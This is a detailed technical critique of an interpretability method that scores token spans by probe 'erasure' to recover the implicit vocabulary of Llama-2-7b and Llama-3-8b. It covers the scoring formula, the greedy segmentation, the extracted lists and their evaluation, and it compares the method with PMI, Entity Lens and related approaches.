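The first term, δ(q, 0), raises the score if the last token becomes hard to read. Only the last token gets this term, because information about the current token drops steeply at the ends of words and names. The drops with a plus sign raise the score when a position loses information about other tokens in the same span.

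The drops with a minus sign penalise a span that starts in the wrong place. The probes showed no sharp loss of the preceding token at the first token of a name. If there is such a loss at the first token of a span, the span has probably cut off the beginning of a longer item. Dividing by 1 + 2n, the number of drops in the formula, gives an average, which is meant to make spans of different lengths comparable.

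### A worked example

Feucht and colleagues illustrate the idea with "Calgary", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into _Cal, g and ary. They give no numbers for this example, so the drops below, for the text "go to Calgary for", are invented.

| State at | Drop for one token back | Drop for two tokens back | Drop for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| _to | 0.05 (_go) | 0 | not needed |
| _Cal | 0.05 (_to) | 0 (_go) | not needed |
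| g | 0.40 (_Cal) | 0.10 (_to) | 0.20 |
| ary | 0.80 (g) | 0.70 (_Cal) | 0.60 |
| _for | 0.10 (ary) | 0.05 (g) | 0.10 |

For the whole word, the last token contributes 0.60. The other drops inside the word are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.70, and the drops for tokens before it are 0.05, 0 and 0.10. The total is

0.60 + (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70) − (0.05 + 0 + 0.10) = 2.35

and dividing by 7 gives 0.336. In the fragment [g, ary], _Cal lies outside the span, so its drops of 0.40 and 0.70 count against the fragment:

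0.60 + 0.80 − (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.70) = 0.20

Dividing by 5 gives 0.04. The next table compares other ways of cutting the same text, assuming that nothing changes at _go.

| Span | Total | Divisor | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ary] | −0.90 | 3 | −0.300 |
| [g, ary] | 0.20 | 5 | 0.040 |
| [_Cal, g] | 0.45 | 5 | 0.090 |
| [_Cal, g, ary] | 2.35 | 7 | 0.336 |
| [_to, _Cal, g, ary] | 2.60 | 9 | 0.289 |
| [_Cal, g, ary, _for] | 2.00 | 9 | 0.222 |
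| [_go, _to, _Cal, g] | 0.80 | 9 | 0.089 |

Adding _to at the front raises the total but lowers the score. The drops for _to at _Cal and g are now added instead of subtracted, which raises the total by 0.30, and the penalty for the new first token lowers it by 0.05, for a net gain of 0.25. Each extra token adds 2 to the divisor, so the longer span would score higher only if the total grew by more than twice the current score, or 0.67.

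The formula penalizes a span for starting too late but not for stopping too early. [_Cal, g] scores low only because it misses the large drops at ary. A span that runs on to _for loses the 0.60 for ary itself, because ary is no longer the last token.

### Length

Dividing by the number of drops doesn't make spans of different lengths fully comparable. Suppose that every drop inside a span is 1, the largest possible value, and that nothing changes for the tokens before it. A span of two or more tokens then has one drop for its last token, n − 1 drops for one token back, and n − 2 for two tokens back. Its score is

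(2n − 2) / (2n + 1)

The other three drops in the divisor come from tokens before the span. Their number stays the same however long the span is, so they affect short spans most. If only the last token shows erasure, as the 2024 curves suggest for names, the score is instead 3/(2n + 1) for spans of three or more tokens.

| Tokens in span | ψ if every inside drop is 1 | ψ if only the last token's drops are 1 |
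|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| 9 | 0.842 | 0.158 |

Longer spans have an advantage if erasure happens throughout the span. If it happens only at the end, three-token spans score highest, and a long name gets a low score even when erasure at its last token is perfect.

A long span can therefore score high only if positions in its middle also lose tokens. Feucht and colleagues extracted the sequence "game goes in extra time, if the scored" from Llama-3-8b, with an average score of 0.472. Because the sequence has at least nine tokens, erasure at its last token can contribute at most 3/19, and the tokens before the span at most another 3/19, for a total of 0.316. The rest must come from drops at earlier positions in the span, so the score doesn't show that anything special happened at "scored".

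The formula doesn't subtract the gradual decline on ordinary text, which makes this worse. If every drop in a text had the same value d, a span of two or more tokens would score d(2n − 5)/(2n + 1). With d = 0.15, the score is −0.03 for two tokens, 0.05 for four and 0.10 for nine, even though no position differs from any other. A fairer score would first subtract the average drop for each offset at ordinary positions. Feucht's script contains a condition that would have limited spans to six tokens, but it is disabled, so the released version scores spans of any length.

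### Scores above the limit

Some two-token words score well above 0.4. In a sentence about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" (dram, atic) scores 0.582 and "twists" (tw, ists) scores 0.555. Multiplying the score for "dramatic" by the divisor of 5 gives a total of 2.91. The two drops inside the word can add up to at most 2, so at least 0.91 must come from tokens before the word. For "twists", at least 0.78 must come from earlier tokens.

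This is possible because the minus sign also applies to negative drops. If a token before the span becomes easier to read between layers 1 and 9, its drop is negative, and subtracting it raises the score. Neither the published formula nor Feucht's code sets negative drops to zero. Feucht and colleagues describe the sign only as a penalty for forgetting tokens outside the span.

The bonus also affects other text. Of the 50 highest-scoring sequences that Feucht and colleagues list for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, 25 score above the limit for their listed length. The listed lengths are not fully reliable. The list for the Pile gives "Ninth" a length of three, but the tokenizer splits it into two tokens, nin and th, in the Monk sentence. If other lengths are also one too high, the correct limits are lower and even more sequences exceed them.

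Much of the bonus probably comes from the early starting layer, since attention may still be bringing in information about the preceding tokens at layer 1. In the Monk sentence, "dramatic" follows "abrupt" and a comma, so the extra 0.91 comes from the comma, which counts twice, and "rupt". The highest score in the sentence therefore depends partly on how much better the probes identify a comma at layer 9 than at layer 1.

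A bonus of this kind makes some sense. The first token of a new unit presumably keeps information about its context, so a rise in that information could help mark a boundary. But for two-token spans, three of the five drops concern the context. If the probes went from complete failure to certainty on all three, the span would score 0.6 with no erasure inside it.

That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that it happened with "dramatic". But a score of 0.582 doesn't by itself prove that any token was erased. Feucht's script saves each document's separate drops, so anyone who reruns it can check how much of a score comes from inside the span. Setting negative drops outside the span to zero would remove the bonus and show how much the rankings depend on it.

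### Single tokens

For a single token at position p, both preceding tokens are outside the span, and the formula becomes

ψ = [δ(p, 0) − δ(p, −1) − δ(p, −2)] / 3

Single tokens don't need entries in an implicit vocabulary, so Feucht and colleagues leave them out of their lists. They still need scores, because the method divides a text into units by going through all possible spans from highest score to lowest and skipping any that overlap one already chosen. A high-scoring piece of a word can therefore prevent the method from finding the whole word.

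The notes to the code by Feucht and colleagues give some of these scores for the Monk sentence. The token "cuss", from "percussive" (per, cuss, ive), scores 0.398, and the ordinary word "using" scores 0.357. Both are above the single-token limit of 0.333, so the tokens before them must have become easier to read overall. Both scores are also higher than the 0.203 for "silences", a word split into multiple tokens. Since the method chose "cuss" by itself, "percussive" can't have scored higher than 0.398.

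At the other end of the range, itions scores −0.335, much like ary alone in the invented example. It is the last piece of "compositions" (compos, itions), and the token before the word is the s of "Monk's". The total is −1.00, so the drops for compos and s together exceed the drop for itions by 1.00. The penalty works as intended here, since itions is clearly not a unit. But the method still left compos and itions as separate pieces, as the coloured text on Feucht and colleagues' project page shows. If much of the drop was for s, which is outside "compositions", it would have lowered the whole word's score too.

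The caption to that coloured text gives the range of scores as 0.0 to 1.0, but the formula allows scores from −1 to 1, and the notes include negative scores.

### The two-token window

Feucht and colleagues trained probes for three tokens back but left that offset out of the score. The omission affects items of four or more tokens. For example, at "astern", the last token of "northeastern" (_n, ort, he, astern), the formula includes "he" and "ort" but not "_n".

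Suppose that the position of astern completely loses information about its own token and the two before it, and that no other position changes. The whole word then scores 3/9, or 0.333, while the tail [ort, he, astern] scores 3/7, or 0.429. The tail scores higher because the formula has no penalty for the loss of _n at astern. The whole word can score higher only if there are also drops at the middle tokens, ort and he, for earlier tokens of the word. If these drops are all equal, each must be more than a fifth as large as the drops at astern. The 2024 curves do show a milder drop at middle tokens, so the drops may often be large enough.

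Including the third offset would solve the problem for four-token words. The divisor would become 1 + 3n, for three drops per token plus one for the last token itself. If astern also lost _n completely, the whole word would score 4/13, or 0.308, and the tail would score (3 − 1)/10, or 0.2. Feucht's script has a disabled line for including this offset, but the paper doesn't compare the two versions. Five-token words would have the same problem, although most split English words are shorter.

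### The choice of layers

Feucht and colleagues chose L = 9 after looking at the accuracy curves for factual prompts and for split words in Wikipedia. They also ran the extraction on Wikipedia text with Llama-2-7b for four other values of L. Precision is the share of extracted sequences that are multi-token words (or names), and recall is the share of the text's multi-token words (or names) that the method extracts.

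| Measure | L = 5 | L = 9 | L = 13 | L = 17 | L = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, words | 0.307 | 0.306 | 0.328 | 0.330 | 0.319 |
| Precision, names | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.169 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| Recall (the same for words and names) | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Precision barely depends on L and is slightly better in later layers. Recall is 0.016 at L = 9 and 0.002 or 0.003 at every other layer. Feucht and colleagues note that recall is best at L = 9 but don't explain the five- to eightfold difference.

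Since precision stays the same and recall falls this much, the method must be extracting far fewer sequences. It extracted 1,808 at L = 9, and the table implies only a few hundred at each of the other values. The score doesn't obviously explain this. Tokens that have become hard to read by layer 9 should mostly still be hard to read at layer 13, so the drops between layers 1 and 13 should be roughly similar to those between layers 1 and 9.

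The jump in recall at layer 9 may have occurred because the other runs used fewer documents. The extraction script can stop early, and the lists keep only sequences that appear more than once, so a smaller sample would produce many fewer entries. Nothing in the paper confirms this guess. Until someone repeats the comparison on the same documents, the jump is weak evidence that layer 9 is special.

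The comparison also keeps the starting layer at 1. Starting at layer 2 or 3 could affect the scores more than changing L does, because the bonus for preceding tokens probably depends on how much information has arrived by the starting layer.

Rerunning either comparison requires the script that extracts whole vocabularies, which loads the matching probes. Feucht's program for dividing a single document lets the user choose different layers for the hidden states, but it always loads the probes for layers 1 and 9. With L = 13, it would apply a layer 9 probe to a layer 13 state, and some of the apparent erasure could come from that mismatch.

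## Extracting a vocabulary list and checking it

The erasure score rates one span at a time. To build a vocabulary from these scores, Feucht and colleagues score every span in a document, cut the document into the spans that score highest, and collect the ones that recur across 500 documents. For Llama-2-7b, probably about a third of the entries are complete names or complete words that the tokenizer splits. For Llama-3-8b, the reported share is about 5%, although some of the difference between the models may come from how the researchers matched the entries.

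### Cutting a document into units

A text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 spans, so a text of 512 tokens has 131,328. The algorithm goes through them from highest score to lowest and accepts each span that shares no token with one it has already accepted. Single tokens count as spans, so every token ends up in exactly one accepted span.

The loops printed in the paper score a span of m tokens m times, which comes to about 22.5 million calculations for 512 tokens. Feucht's code scores each span once, and anyone implementing the method from the paper should change the loops to do the same.

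This is a greedy method, meaning that it takes the best available span at each step and never reconsiders. It can therefore miss the best way to divide the whole text. Suppose that "high school bus driver" is four tokens, with these invented scores:

| Span | Score |
|---|---|
| school bus | 0.30 |
| high school | 0.28 |
| bus driver | 0.28 |
| Any span of three or four words | 0.10 |
| Any single word | −0.05 |

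The algorithm accepts "school bus" first. This blocks the other two pairs and leaves "high" and "driver" as single words, for a total of 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.20. Dividing the text into "high school" and "bus driver" would give 0.56.

A standard technique called dynamic programming would find the best total. If best(j) is the highest total for the first j tokens, then

best(j) = max over i of [best(i − 1) + ψ(i, j)], with best(0) = 0

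where ψ(i, j) is the score of the span from token i to token j. This needs the same 131,328 scores and no more. But the highest total isn't obviously the right goal, because adding up scores favours many short units over a few long ones whenever the scores are positive. Multiplying each score by the length of its span would remove that advantage. Feucht and colleagues don't compare the greedy method with any alternative, so it is unclear how often the choice matters.

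### The Thelonious Monk passage

The passage about Monk's music contains 15 words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits, counting "Monk's". The algorithm puts five of them back together exactly: "dramatic" (0.582), "twists" (0.555), "stride" (0.315), "melodic" (0.234) and "silences" (0.203).

It also produces six other multi-token units. The best is "low bass" (0.415), which is part of "low bass notes" and has a fairly transparent meaning. The other five all include punctuation: "flat ninths," (0.339), "Monk'" (0.321), "s," (0.183), "together," (0.028) and ", and fast whole" (0.016).

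The odd unit "s," results from an earlier choice by the algorithm. In the scores Feucht and colleagues provide with their code, the single token "fifth" has a score of 0.384, so the algorithm accepts it before it reaches "fifths". The leftover plural "s" then joins the comma.

Other leftovers have negative scores, such as ations (−0.231) from "improvisations", ive (−0.080) from "percussive" and itions (−0.335) from "compositions". The algorithm accepts itions only because it has already accepted compos as a single token and must also assign the rest of the word to a segment.

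The algorithm has no minimum score. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues colour only the multi-token units that score above 0.10, but they don't mention a cut-off for the vocabulary lists. A unit like ", and fast whole" could therefore enter a list if it appeared in two documents.

### From documents to a list

Feucht and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 Wikipedia articles and 500 documents from the Pile. They dropped the single tokens, averaged the score of each remaining sequence over all its occurrences, and kept the sequences that appeared more than once. This gave the following numbers of entries:

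| Model | Wikipedia | Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1,808 | 1,658 |
| Llama-3-8b | 892 | 819 |

Feucht's extraction script reads only the first 256 tokens of each document. If the published lists used the same setting, each is based on at most 128,000 tokens of text.

The script doesn't reproduce the lists by itself, because it doesn't remove sequences that occur only once. The entries it prints at the end as the top 50 are the first 51 it found, unsorted. Anyone who reruns it has to filter and sort the saved results to get the lists.

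Keeping only repeated sequences removes a lot of noise, but most entries still rest on little data. Of the 50 highest-scoring entries for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, 38 have exactly two occurrences. An average of two scores can easily be high by chance, and sorting by the average moves such entries to the top. "North Dakota", with ten occurrences and an average of 0.601, is much better supported than the top entry, "Gottsche", with two occurrences and an average of 0.685.

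### What the lists contain

Many of the top entries for Llama-2-7b are plausible vocabulary items. On Wikipedia, they include "intermittently", "encompasses", "Mediterranean", "Kuwait" and "Czech Republic". On the Pile, they also include technical terms such as "peptides", "wild type" and "VPN".

At least 35 of the top 50 Wikipedia entries look like complete words or names. This count is rough because some could be pieces of something longer ("gloss" could come from "glossary"). The proportion is still well above that for the whole list, which suggests that higher-scoring entries are more likely to be real units. Feucht and colleagues report precision only for whole lists. Reporting it for the top 100 or top 500 entries would show how far down a list the entries remain useful.

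The same lists contain obvious fragments. "Enn State" is presumably Penn State without its P, "Eurocop" is most of "Eurocopter", and "liquid cry" is the start of "liquid crystal". "Enn State" and "liquid cry" each occur three times, so the method repeats these errors.

The listed lengths seem to be one too high because they include the start marker. "Czech Republic", for example, has a length of three. By that count, "storm", "fiction", "iron" and "bore", each with a length of two, would be single tokens, which the lists are supposed to exclude. The researchers probably measured the lengths afterwards by retokenizing each entry by itself. "Storm" may be one token when it stands alone but two when it follows other letters, as in "thunderstorm". If so, these four entries are probably fragments of longer words, or come from places where no space came before them.

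Llama-3-8b's lists look quite different. On Wikipedia, 29 of its top 50 entries contain more than one word, compared with 8 for Llama-2-7b. Some are good candidates for units of meaning, such as "Royal Navy", "São Paulo" and "gold medalists". Others are boilerplate that appears in many articles, such as "may refer to:", "1992 births", "its population was" and "External links", which occurs 69 times. Still others are fragments, such as "an unincorpor" and "age of the United Kingdom", which is probably the end of "Peerage of the United Kingdom".

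On the Pile, most of Llama-3-8b's top entries are pieces of code and mathematical notation. The highest-scoring one (0.628) consists of the HTML tags that end one table cell and begin the next. The list also includes "reticulum", "trachea" and "thank you for your understanding". Only one entry, "INSURANCE", appears in the top 50 for both models on the Pile, and none does on Wikipedia.

The more-than-once rule favours boilerplate when units are long. A single word like "Kuwait" can easily appear in two unrelated articles, but a phrase of five or six tokens will rarely recur word for word unless it is a template or formula. The lists therefore reflect the documents as much as the model. Feucht and colleagues say the process depends heavily on the data, which is why they give results for both collections.

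### Precision and recall

Feucht and colleagues checked the lists against two categories of sequence that are likely to be lexical items: multi-token words and the names that spaCy finds. The table gives precision (the share of a list that belongs to the category) and recall (the share of the category that is in the list).

| Model | Text | Precision, words | Recall, words | Precision, names | Recall, names |
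|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Wikipedia | 0.306 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.016 |
| Llama-2-7b | Pile | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3-8b | Wikipedia | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3-8b | Pile | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

Feucht and colleagues also report the share of entries that are either multi-token words or names. The share is 44.9% on Wikipedia and 29.68% on the Pile for Llama-2-7b, and 5% and 3% for Llama-3-8b.

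The 44.9% is probably too high. It is the sum of the two precisions, 30.6% and 14.3%, and adding them is correct only if no entry belongs to both categories. But "Kuwait", "Lancaster" and "Leuven" are both names and single words that the tokenizer splits. The sum counts these entries twice unless the researchers first removed names from the word category. Feucht's script for the probe tests doesn't remove them when it collects multi-token words.

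If the categories overlap, the true share is between 30.6% (if every name is also a split word) and 44.9% (if none is). It is probably near the lower end, because Llama-2-7b's top 50 Wikipedia entries include at least ten single-word names but only two complete multi-word names, "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". If five out of six names in the full list were single words, the true share would be about 33%.

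The Pile figure seems to be calculated differently. The two precisions add up to 37.6%, but the reported share of 29.68% is almost the same as the precision for words alone. If the share counted both words and names, with no item counted twice, it could be this low only if nearly every name on the list were also a split word, which entries like "John Arena" make unlikely. The difference between 44.9% and 29.68% is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of text differ, especially since precision for words is nearly the same on both.

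Recall is below 2% in every case, but this probably makes the method look worse than it is. Based on the table, the Llama-2-7b Wikipedia list contains about 553 multi-token words. Since recall is 1.6%, the total must be about 34,600 such words, which is a lot for 500 article openings. If the extraction covered at most 128,000 tokens, that many words of at least two tokens each would take up more than half of them. The total may count repeated words several times, or include parts of the articles that the extraction never reached. The released code doesn't include the calculation, so it's hard to say which.

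The filter lowers recall further because it excludes any word that occurs only once in the documents, however clearly the model treats it as a unit. In most texts, around half of the distinct words occur only once, and the share should be higher among split words because they tend to be rare. Nothing in the paper suggests that Feucht and colleagues left these words out of the total. If 70% of the words in the total occurred only once, recall among the rest would be 5.3% instead of 1.6%.

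A word that occurs twice enters the list only if the algorithm picks it out both times. In the Monk passage, the algorithm recovered a third of the split words. If it had a one-in-three chance at each occurrence, a word that occurred twice would enter the list one time in nine, and a word that occurred five times about 54% of the time. A short passage chosen as an illustration doesn't give a good estimate of the real rate, but the calculation shows that the list's recall can be far lower than the algorithm's. The share of split words that the algorithm puts back together in running text, before any filtering, would be more informative.

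### Why Llama-3-8b scores so much lower

Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their tokenizers. With a larger vocabulary, more words are already single tokens, so the remaining multi-token units are longer phrases and chunks of code. This fits the contents of the lists and could explain the lower precision, since a phrase like "gold medalists" counts as an error in the comparison with words and names.

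It explains the lower recall less well. If recall covers only the words that Llama-3-8b's tokenizer splits, having fewer such words shouldn't make them harder to find. Yet recall for words falls from 0.016 to 0.001. Part of the fall could come from the filter, because the words that a larger tokenizer still splits are rarer and less likely to occur twice. But the method also misses split words within a document. In the programming example on Feucht and colleagues' project page, it joins "tl;dr" and "ugly workarounds" but leaves "googled" split into "goog" and "led", and "behold" into "beh" and "old".

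Weaker probes could produce the same pattern. Words made of rare fragments get low scores if the probes had too few examples to learn from, and this should affect Llama-3-8b more. Phrases made of common tokens would then rank highest. The lists alone can't show whether the probes or the tokenizers are responsible, because both explanations predict more phrases and fewer split words. One could retrain the Llama-3-8b probes on about 1.7 million tokens, which would give each entry as many examples on average as in Llama-2-7b. If the split words came back, weak probes were the cause.

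Some of Llama-3-8b's highest-scoring units are hard to defend as vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues compare how Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b divide a Wikipedia article about a Paralympic swimmer. Llama-2-7b's highest-scoring unit is "Australian Institute" (0.579), from "Australian Institute of Sport". Llama-3-8b's is a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and an opening quotation mark (0.443). In the programming example, the highest-scoring units are "submodel" (0.559) for Llama-2-7b and "re really brave:" (0.634) for Llama-3-8b. The score's bias towards long spans is a more likely cause than a larger tokenizer, which might explain why a model stores "tl;dr" but not why it would store the beginning of a sentence about a swimmer.

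The evaluation may also be faulty. A precision of 0.010 for names means that only about nine of Llama-3-8b's 892 Wikipedia entries counted as names. But its top 50 alone include ten: "Chuck Liddell", "Almeida", "Pittsburgh", "Alistair", "East Bay", "São Paulo", "Atlantic City", "Asenath", "Royal Navy" and the language name "Swahili". SpaCy may have missed one or two of these, but it would be strange if the other 842 entries contained almost no names.

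One possible cause is the space before a word. Llama-3-8b's tokenizer keeps the leading space in " Royal Navy" when it decodes tokens, while Llama-2-7b's drops it. If the evaluation looked for exact matches in a list of words and names without leading spaces, most correct entries for Llama-3-8b would have counted as wrong. The ones that matched would mainly have been words at the start of a line or after a bracket.

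The same detail could inflate the number of words to be found, which would lower recall. Feucht's probe-testing script decides whether a word is split into several tokens by tokenizing it without the space before it. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer adds the space automatically, but Llama-3-8b's does not, so it may split a word that would be a single token in the middle of a sentence. This might also explain the surprisingly high count of split words for Llama-3-8b in the probe tests.

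This is a guess, since the evaluation code isn't public, but it would be easy to test by removing the spaces and recalculating the table. Until someone does, the 5% and 3% are poor evidence that the method works much worse on Llama-3-8b. The large number of phrases in its lists doesn't depend on this calculation, so that part of the contrast is real.

### No answer key and no baseline

Even a perfect calculation of precision would have limited meaning, because nobody has a list of the sequences that Llama-2-7b treats as units. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a sequence scores high because the model treats it as a unit or because of an error in the method. Words and names are a stand-in for the missing list, so "Thank you for your understanding" counts as an error even if the model does store it, and a split word counts as a success even if the model has never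 learned it.

Words are also too easy a test, because spaces mark where they begin and end. A program that joined all the tokens between spaces would reach 100% precision and recall without looking at a hidden state. Finding split words can therefore support the claim that the score tracks something real, but not that it is useful. The method would be most useful for phrases and idioms, where spaces don't help and there is no reference list to check the results against.

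A better way to judge the precision of 30.6% is to compare it with that of a simpler method. The paper gives no such baseline, but the Monk passage provides a rough one. The passage has 78 tokens and therefore 77 pairs of neighbouring tokens. Nine of these pairs are complete words, such as "abrupt" (ab, rupt), so a pair chosen at random would be a word about 12% of the time. The algorithm chose seven two-token units, of which four (57%) were words. This is a small sample from an example the researchers selected, but it suggests the method does considerably better than chance.

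Beating chance is a weak test, because text statistics alone can find many units. "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic" would rank high in any list of tokens that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict, and "External links" would rank high in a simple count of repeated phrases. One could run these methods on the same 500 documents, keep the same number of entries, and compare precision. Another control would keep the algorithm but shuffle the drops in probability among positions in each document, so that the scores were unrelated to the words. If the real scores did no better than text statistics, the lists would mainly show which sequences are common in the documents, which one could learn without a model's hidden states.

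## Other ways to find the units a model recognises

Counting words is the simplest alternative to erasure because it doesn't need a model. Other methods, like erasure, use hidden states. Some test whether the model can write out a word or name from a single state, and others test whether the model's answers change when researchers remove or replace a word's representation.

### Units from text statistics alone

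Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often words occur together than chance predicts. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024), which credits the measure to Church and Hanks, gives this formula for two words:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [N · c(xy) / (c(x) · c(y))]

Here N is the number of words in the text, c(x) and c(y) are the counts of the two words, and c(xy) is the number of times they occur side by side. A score of 0 means the pair is as common as chance predicts, and each additional point means it is twice as common relative to chance. The counts below are invented. They assume a text of one million words and ignore capitalisation.

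| Pair | First word | Second word | Together | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north dakota | 500 | 50 | 40 | 0.025 | 10.6 |
| of the | 30,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 2.2 |
| the who | 60,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 120 | −3.6 |
| Two words that occur only once, side by side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 19.9 |

The last row shows a well-known weakness of PMI. Two misprints that happen to be neighbours score higher than "North Dakota", so a minimum count is necessary. *SupraTok* (Tănase and Pelican, 2025) uses PMI to find candidates for a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. Its first search requires a PMI of 2.0 and at least 100 occurrences. "Of the" would pass, which suits a tokenizer designed to shorten text but not a search for units of meaning.

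Longer sequences need a different formula. Tănase and Pelican divide the probability of the whole sequence by the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose that "is" occurs 10,000 times in the invented text and "North Dakota is" occurs twice. The longer sequence then scores 13.0, more than "North Dakota" itself, because it contains a strong pair. *GeneMask* (2023), a study of gene sequences, uses a stricter formula from earlier language research:

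PMI(w₁ … wₙ) = min over σ of log₂ [p(w₁ … wₙ) / Π p(s)]

Here σ is any way of cutting the sequence into two or more parts, and the product runs over those parts s. A sequence scores high only if every cut gives a high value. Cutting the example into "North Dakota" and "is" gives only 2.3, so its score is 2.3.

*PMI-Masking* (2020) used PMI to build a list of 800,000 sequences, which covered about half of the tokens in its training text. It used the list to train a language model to fill in gaps, hiding each sequence as a whole. The erasure lists are far shorter but also come from far less text, so comparing the lengths doesn't show which method finds more sequences.

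A phrase can be frequent in text without being a unit inside a model. For example, a model need not store "of the" as a unit, because the meaning follows from the two words. Frequency counts may also come from text the model wasn't trained on, or include boilerplate that it processes as a series of ordinary words. High PMI is somewhat better evidence than frequency, but it is also measured from text rather than from the model.

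Conversely, a model can recognise a sequence with low PMI. The band name "The Who" consists of two very common words, so its PMI can be negative even if a model recognises the band. A model can also recognise a sequence it has rarely or never seen, as when Llama-2-7b recovers "development" from the pieces of "develoment". PMI can't detect this, because it gives a sequence the same score for every model.

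### Writing out a name from one state

Morand and colleagues used Entity Lens to regenerate up to 65% of names exactly from the hidden state at the last token. The method works like Patchscopes, except that a trained vector replaces the written instruction. They trained one vector for each layer on news sentences with labelled names and left the model's weights unchanged.

The 65% should be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the model's layers. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with under 3 billion parameters, the embedding of the last token alone was enough to regenerate 33% of names. Some names are a single token (about 13% of the test set with the Pythia tokenizer), and others can be guessed from their last token. The layers therefore account for roughly half of Phi-2's best result of 64%.

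Exact matching is also a strict standard. Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city, for "Rangoon", and "John Major" for "Major". Both count as failures, although the model seems to have identified the right city and a plausible person. Other errors were real confusions, such as "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini". An answer like "Yangon" is arguably a success when testing whether a model treats a name as a unit, because it preserves the meaning without the tokens.

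A name's frequency in the Pile mattered more than its length in tokens. This fits the idea of a stored vocabulary, because a model has more chances to learn a common name. It also means that any method favouring frequent sequences will agree with Entity Lens to some extent, even if it measures nothing about the model.

In a second version of the test, the model also receives the original sentence and can copy the name from it. This version may be more relevant for finding units, because the model has to work out where the name begins. Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names. When Morand and colleagues instead trained the instruction vector on random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced at most 19% of them, although it only had to copy a token and the two before it. This low score suggests that the model finds the start of a name by some means other than counting tokens.

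Averaging the states at all of a name's tokens improved regeneration of the name but made facts, such as a landmark's country, harder to predict from the result. So the state that best preserves a name's wording is not always the best representation of what the name refers to.

Once trained, Entity Lens can be applied to any position in a text, not just the end of a known name. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris, the City of Light" at "Lights" in one middle layer. But it always produces an answer, even from the embedding of "The", where it gave "U.S. News & World Report". It would need a way to reject such answers before it could be used to search a document for units.

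### Removing or replacing a unit

A model that can write out a word may not use that ability when it processes text. Two studies from 2026 therefore changed the representation of a word or phrase and measured the effect on the model's answers.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models questions split into single characters. They then compared each hidden state with the model's input embeddings and took the five closest tokens. If T is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce for the question, and P(ℓ) is the set of all tokens found at layer ℓ, the recovery score is

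R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

The score is lenient because it counts a token even if it appears at the wrong place in the question. Counting only matches at a token's own characters lowered the scores slightly but did not change the pattern across layers much. The table gives the ranges across four question-answering tests, with the recovery score taken from the best layer.

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy lost when the question is split into characters |
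|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, and its recovery score stayed high after that. Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest in a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. This late rise probably helped little with the questions, since Llama's accuracy fell so much. Qwen's result is harder to explain, because it had the lowest recovery scores and still answered about as well as Gemma. A state may contain a word in a form that is useful to the model but doesn't resemble the word's input embedding.

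Within a family, larger models recovered more in the early layers, and splitting lowered their scores less. On one test, splitting the question lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 33.7 points and Gemma-2-9B's by only 3.5. PMI could not have predicted this difference, because the text was the same for both models.

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each token's direction from the states at its characters:

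h ← h − (h · w)w

Here w is the token's vector in the model's output matrix. The operation removes the whole component along w only if w has length 1. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly at all when it started late. In Llama, removing the quarter of tokens recovered early caused most of the drop in accuracy. However, each removal continued to the last layer, so starting earlier also meant intervening in more layers. The researchers don't report removing random directions for comparison, which would show how much of the drop was specific to the words.

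They also stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another. In a question about the capital of France, doing this only for the letters of "France" lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18. The model still favoured capital cities, with Rome at 0.17 and Berlin at 0.12, but no longer clearly favoured the capital of France. This is good evidence that the model needs to combine the letters, though it is a single example.

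The method can't find an implicit vocabulary, because it recognises only tokens already in the tokenizer's vocabulary. For "northeastern", it could at best recover the fragments that the tokenizer splits the word into.

Concept Lens, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), doesn't have this restriction. It is designed to identify phrases that a model represents internally but that don't appear in the text. For example, a prompt may describe an object whose gravity traps light and ask for the name of its boundary. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent "black hole".

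Concept Lens starts with an existing method that ranks single tokens by how strongly a hidden state favours them. In this example, "black" ranks eighth. The model then completes such tokens into candidate phrases, using the prompt as context. To score "black hole", the researchers place it in a fixed text with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They take the states at selected positions in that sentence, subtract what is normally there, and average the results to get a vector for "black hole". The score measures how closely this vector matches the original state after both are converted to the same form.

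Gong and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts. The right phrase ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases with one token-ranking method and 54.5% with another. Adding the right phrase to the candidates raised that share to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and ranking method. Most failures therefore happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

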